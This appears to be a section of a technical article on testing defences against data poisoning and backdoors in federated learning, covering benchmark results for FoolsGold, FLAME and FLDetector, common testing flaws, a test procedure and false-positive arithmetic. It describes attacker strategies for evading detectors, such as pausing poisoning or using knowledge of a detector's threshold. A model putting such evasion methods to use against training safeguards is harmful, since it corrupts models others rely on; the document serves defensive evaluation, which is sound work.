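FoolsGold reduced the average success rate of data-poisoning attacks on MNIST from 76.7% to 47.9%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 89.6% to 49.9%. FLAME did better on both measures, with an attack success rate of 22.2% and accuracy of 95.3%. FoolsGold failed to run on CIFAR-10, which the researchers attribute to settings that don't adapt to the task. It also took 1,634 times as long as plain averaging, while most robust rules took 15 to 53 times as long.

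The benchmark didn't include FLDetector or FLANDERS, so it says little about detectors that predict updates.

### FLDetector against informed attackers

Khan and colleagues retested FLDetector with an untargeted attack on three datasets, after slightly altering the images or labels to make the tasks harder. FLDetector made no mistakes on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. On FEMNIST, it missed every attacker and flagged no honest clients, although it had caught every attacker on that dataset in the original tests.

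Khan and colleagues attribute FLDetector's failure to the natural variation in people's handwriting, which they say makes malicious updates hard to distinguish from honest ones. But FLDetector's original tests used the same naturally varied data. The failure may instead have come from the clustering step, because FLDetector flags no clients when that step finds only one cluster.

They then designed an attack using knowledge of how FLDetector makes its predictions. The table shows the results when 20% of clients are malicious, again listing missed attackers first and flagged honest clients second.

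| Dataset | One local step per round | Full local training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% / 45% | 100% / 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% / 62% | 100% / 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% / 35% | 67% / 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

FLDetector caught every attacker in only two of the 32 combinations of dataset, training procedure and share of attackers. It had already missed every attacker on FEMNIST, so that row isn't evidence that the new attack worked. The error rates also don't measure how much damage the attackers did, and FLDetector's designers had found that updates close to its predictions were less harmful.

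### Common weaknesses in published tests

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and found several testing practices that make a defence look stronger than it is. About 30% of the papers relied on MNIST, half used IID data, and 40% used only simple attacks such as label flipping. Only 24% tested cross-device training, and 4% measured accuracy for individual clients.

MNIST is a poor test of a detector because models learn it so easily. When Khan and colleagues combined the trimmed mean with normal local training, an attack by 20% of clients reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST but by as much as 50 points on CIFAR-10. A detector may therefore appear to protect an MNIST model when the attack would have done little damage anyway.

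Tests on non-IID data can also be misleading, depending on how researchers divide the data among clients. Jia and colleagues and Dou and colleagues both used a common method that assigns each class of images mainly to one group of clients, so clients in the same group have very similar data. Another method draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, so individual clients differ in both their mix of classes and how much data they have.

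On Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean, an attack reduced accuracy from 84% to 75% with the first method and from 86% to 59% with the second, each at its most uneven setting. The first method may also cause false alarms in a detector that looks for clusters, because the data already contains clusters.

Testing with an unrealistic number of attackers can exaggerate the need for a detector. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts by 342,477 Stack Overflow users, with 50 taking part in each round. An attacker would need more than 60,000 accounts to control 20% of these clients. When the attacker controlled less than 5% of clients, the attack they tried had no effect, even on plain averaging.

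FLDetector was not tested in this setting because too few clients return. All the results above for FLDetector and FoolsGold come from tests in which every client took part in every round.

### A test procedure

The following procedure compares a stateful detector with simpler options on a copy of the planned system. It can use simulated clients, as long as their data resembles the real clients' data.

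1. **Copy the real training settings.** Use the same network, number of local steps, number of clients and number sampled per round.
2. **Divide the data realistically.** Keep each owner's data together where possible, and otherwise use a Dirichlet distribution.
3. **Choose alternatives.** Run plain averaging, a robust rule and a stateless detector under the same conditions.
4. **Shuffle the records.** Run the stateful detector again with each client's record assigned to a random client. If the results hardly change, the records aren't helping.
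5. **Run every scenario in the table below.** Use a realistic share of attackers and then a larger one.
6. **Repeat each run** with different starting weights, client samples and attackers.

| Scenario | What the attackers do |
|---|---|
| No attack | Nothing |
| Constant attack | Poison every update from the first round |
| Late start | Behave honestly for the first half of training |
| Stop and resume | Poison one update in five, then try alternating blocks of 50 rounds |
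| New identity | Register again after each flag |
| Rebuild | Attack from the first round of a new model |
| Informed attack | Use full knowledge of the detector's rules, window and threshold |

The stop-and-resume scenario matters because pausing may not weaken an attack. In a test by Jia and colleagues that used plain averaging, a backdoor succeeded on 68% of triggered images when attackers poisoned every round, 73% when they poisoned every fifth round, and 12% when they poisoned every tenth.

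To rebuild the model, the server should start from new random weights and carry over only the records it would keep in actual use. If the server will use FedRecover, the test should include the detector's mistakes. Khan and colleagues found that when the detector missed 30% of attackers and removed 30% of honest clients, the recovered model reached 67% accuracy, compared with 66% for the poisoned model and 82% for a model trained without an attack.

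Someone other than the detector's designer should prepare the informed attack and measure the damage as well as the detection rate, because an attack that avoids detection but does no harm is not a serious failure.

A detector needs to be tested in repeated runs because attackers in the same run usually succeed or fail together. If a run has 20 attackers, catching all of them is closer to one success than to 20. If a detector succeeds in all of five independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Succeeding in all of 30 runs would lower that limit to about 10%.

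### What to record

An average over the whole run can hide when a detector fails and which clients it affects. The operator should record these measures for every run:

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Error rates by round | Separately for clients with and without a usable record |
| Rounds until detection | From an attacker's first poisoned update to its first flag, including attackers never caught |
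| Honest clients removed | Which clients, how often and what data they hold |
| Bytes kept | Largest amount stored at any time, including backups |
| Client work repeated | Training rounds that clients repeat after restarts or during recovery |
| Model quality | Attack success, and accuracy for each class and client |

If clients take part only occasionally, the operator should also count how many rounds the attacker takes part in before it is detected. A detection delay of 60 rounds means about six poisoned updates from an attacker sampled every ten rounds, but 60 from one that takes part in every round.

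The amount of repeated work is meaningful only when compared with an alternative. In one FedRecover test, Khan and colleagues had clients train in 40 rounds while the server estimated the remaining updates. The recovered model reached about 76% accuracy. A model trained from scratch for 40 rounds, without the attackers, reached about 80% and needed no archive.

Accuracy by class matters when some classes are rare. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then attacked the model. Its overall accuracy was 48%, but the average of its accuracies on each class was 27%, because the overall figure mostly reflected the common class.

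### How false positives add up

A false positive rate that looks low in one round can affect most honest clients over a long run. If a detector wrongly flags a client with probability p in each round, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false flag in R rounds is:

$$1-(1-p)^R$$

If a detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest client each time it judges that client, the client has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of being flagged at least once in 100 judged rounds.

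| False positive rate per round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

If the server expelled clients at the first flag, the detector's false-positive rate would have to be about 0.05% per round to keep the loss of honest clients to 5% over 100 rounds.

The server could instead wait for several flags before removing a client. Requiring three flags within ten rounds would reduce the 63% to about 0.3%, but attackers would also stay longer.

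This rule works only if errors are spread randomly across clients. A client with unusual data and a 20% chance of a false flag in each round would almost certainly be removed within 100 rounds. An average false-flag rate of 1% across 80 clients could even come from a single client that the detector flags in 80% of rounds.

The operator can check this by counting flags per client. If false flags are independent and occur at a rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 80 honest clients receives six or more in 100 rounds is only about 4%. A count that high therefore suggests that the detector is reacting to something specific about that client. Detectors with a window also tend to produce false flags in runs, because consecutive ten-round averages share nine rounds.

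### Signs of failure

If a detector's scores separate clients by data type, it may be mistaking unusual data for poisoning. To check, the operator can group clients in the run without an attack by their most common class or type of organisation, and compare the groups' average scores. If the gap between two honest groups is as large as the gap between honest clients and attackers in other runs, the detector can't reliably tell unusual data from poisoning. The attackers in the tests should also hold different types of data, so that the detector can't succeed by recognising only one type.

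Overall accuracy can also hide weak forecasts when a record consists mostly of fallback values. With ten of 100 clients sampled per round, FLANDERS would use its rule for absent clients in about 90% of cases. Suppose this rule classified 96% of clients correctly and the forecasts, which use the record, only 86%. Overall accuracy would still be 95%. Replacement entries for flagged clients also count as fallback values.

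A detector that never flags any client has a false positive rate of zero, as FLDetector did on FEMNIST. The operator can check for this by adding one client that sends an obviously harmful update, such as one multiplied by 100. If the detector misses that client, the clustering step or the threshold probably isn't working.

After deployment, the operator no longer knows which clients are malicious, so it is hard to notice when the detector flags honest clients and passes malicious ones, as happened in the A Little Is Enough tests. One safeguard is to run a few honest clients with varied data and keep their identities hidden from the detector. If the detector starts flagging them more often than it did in testing, the server should stop removing clients automatically until someone finds the cause.
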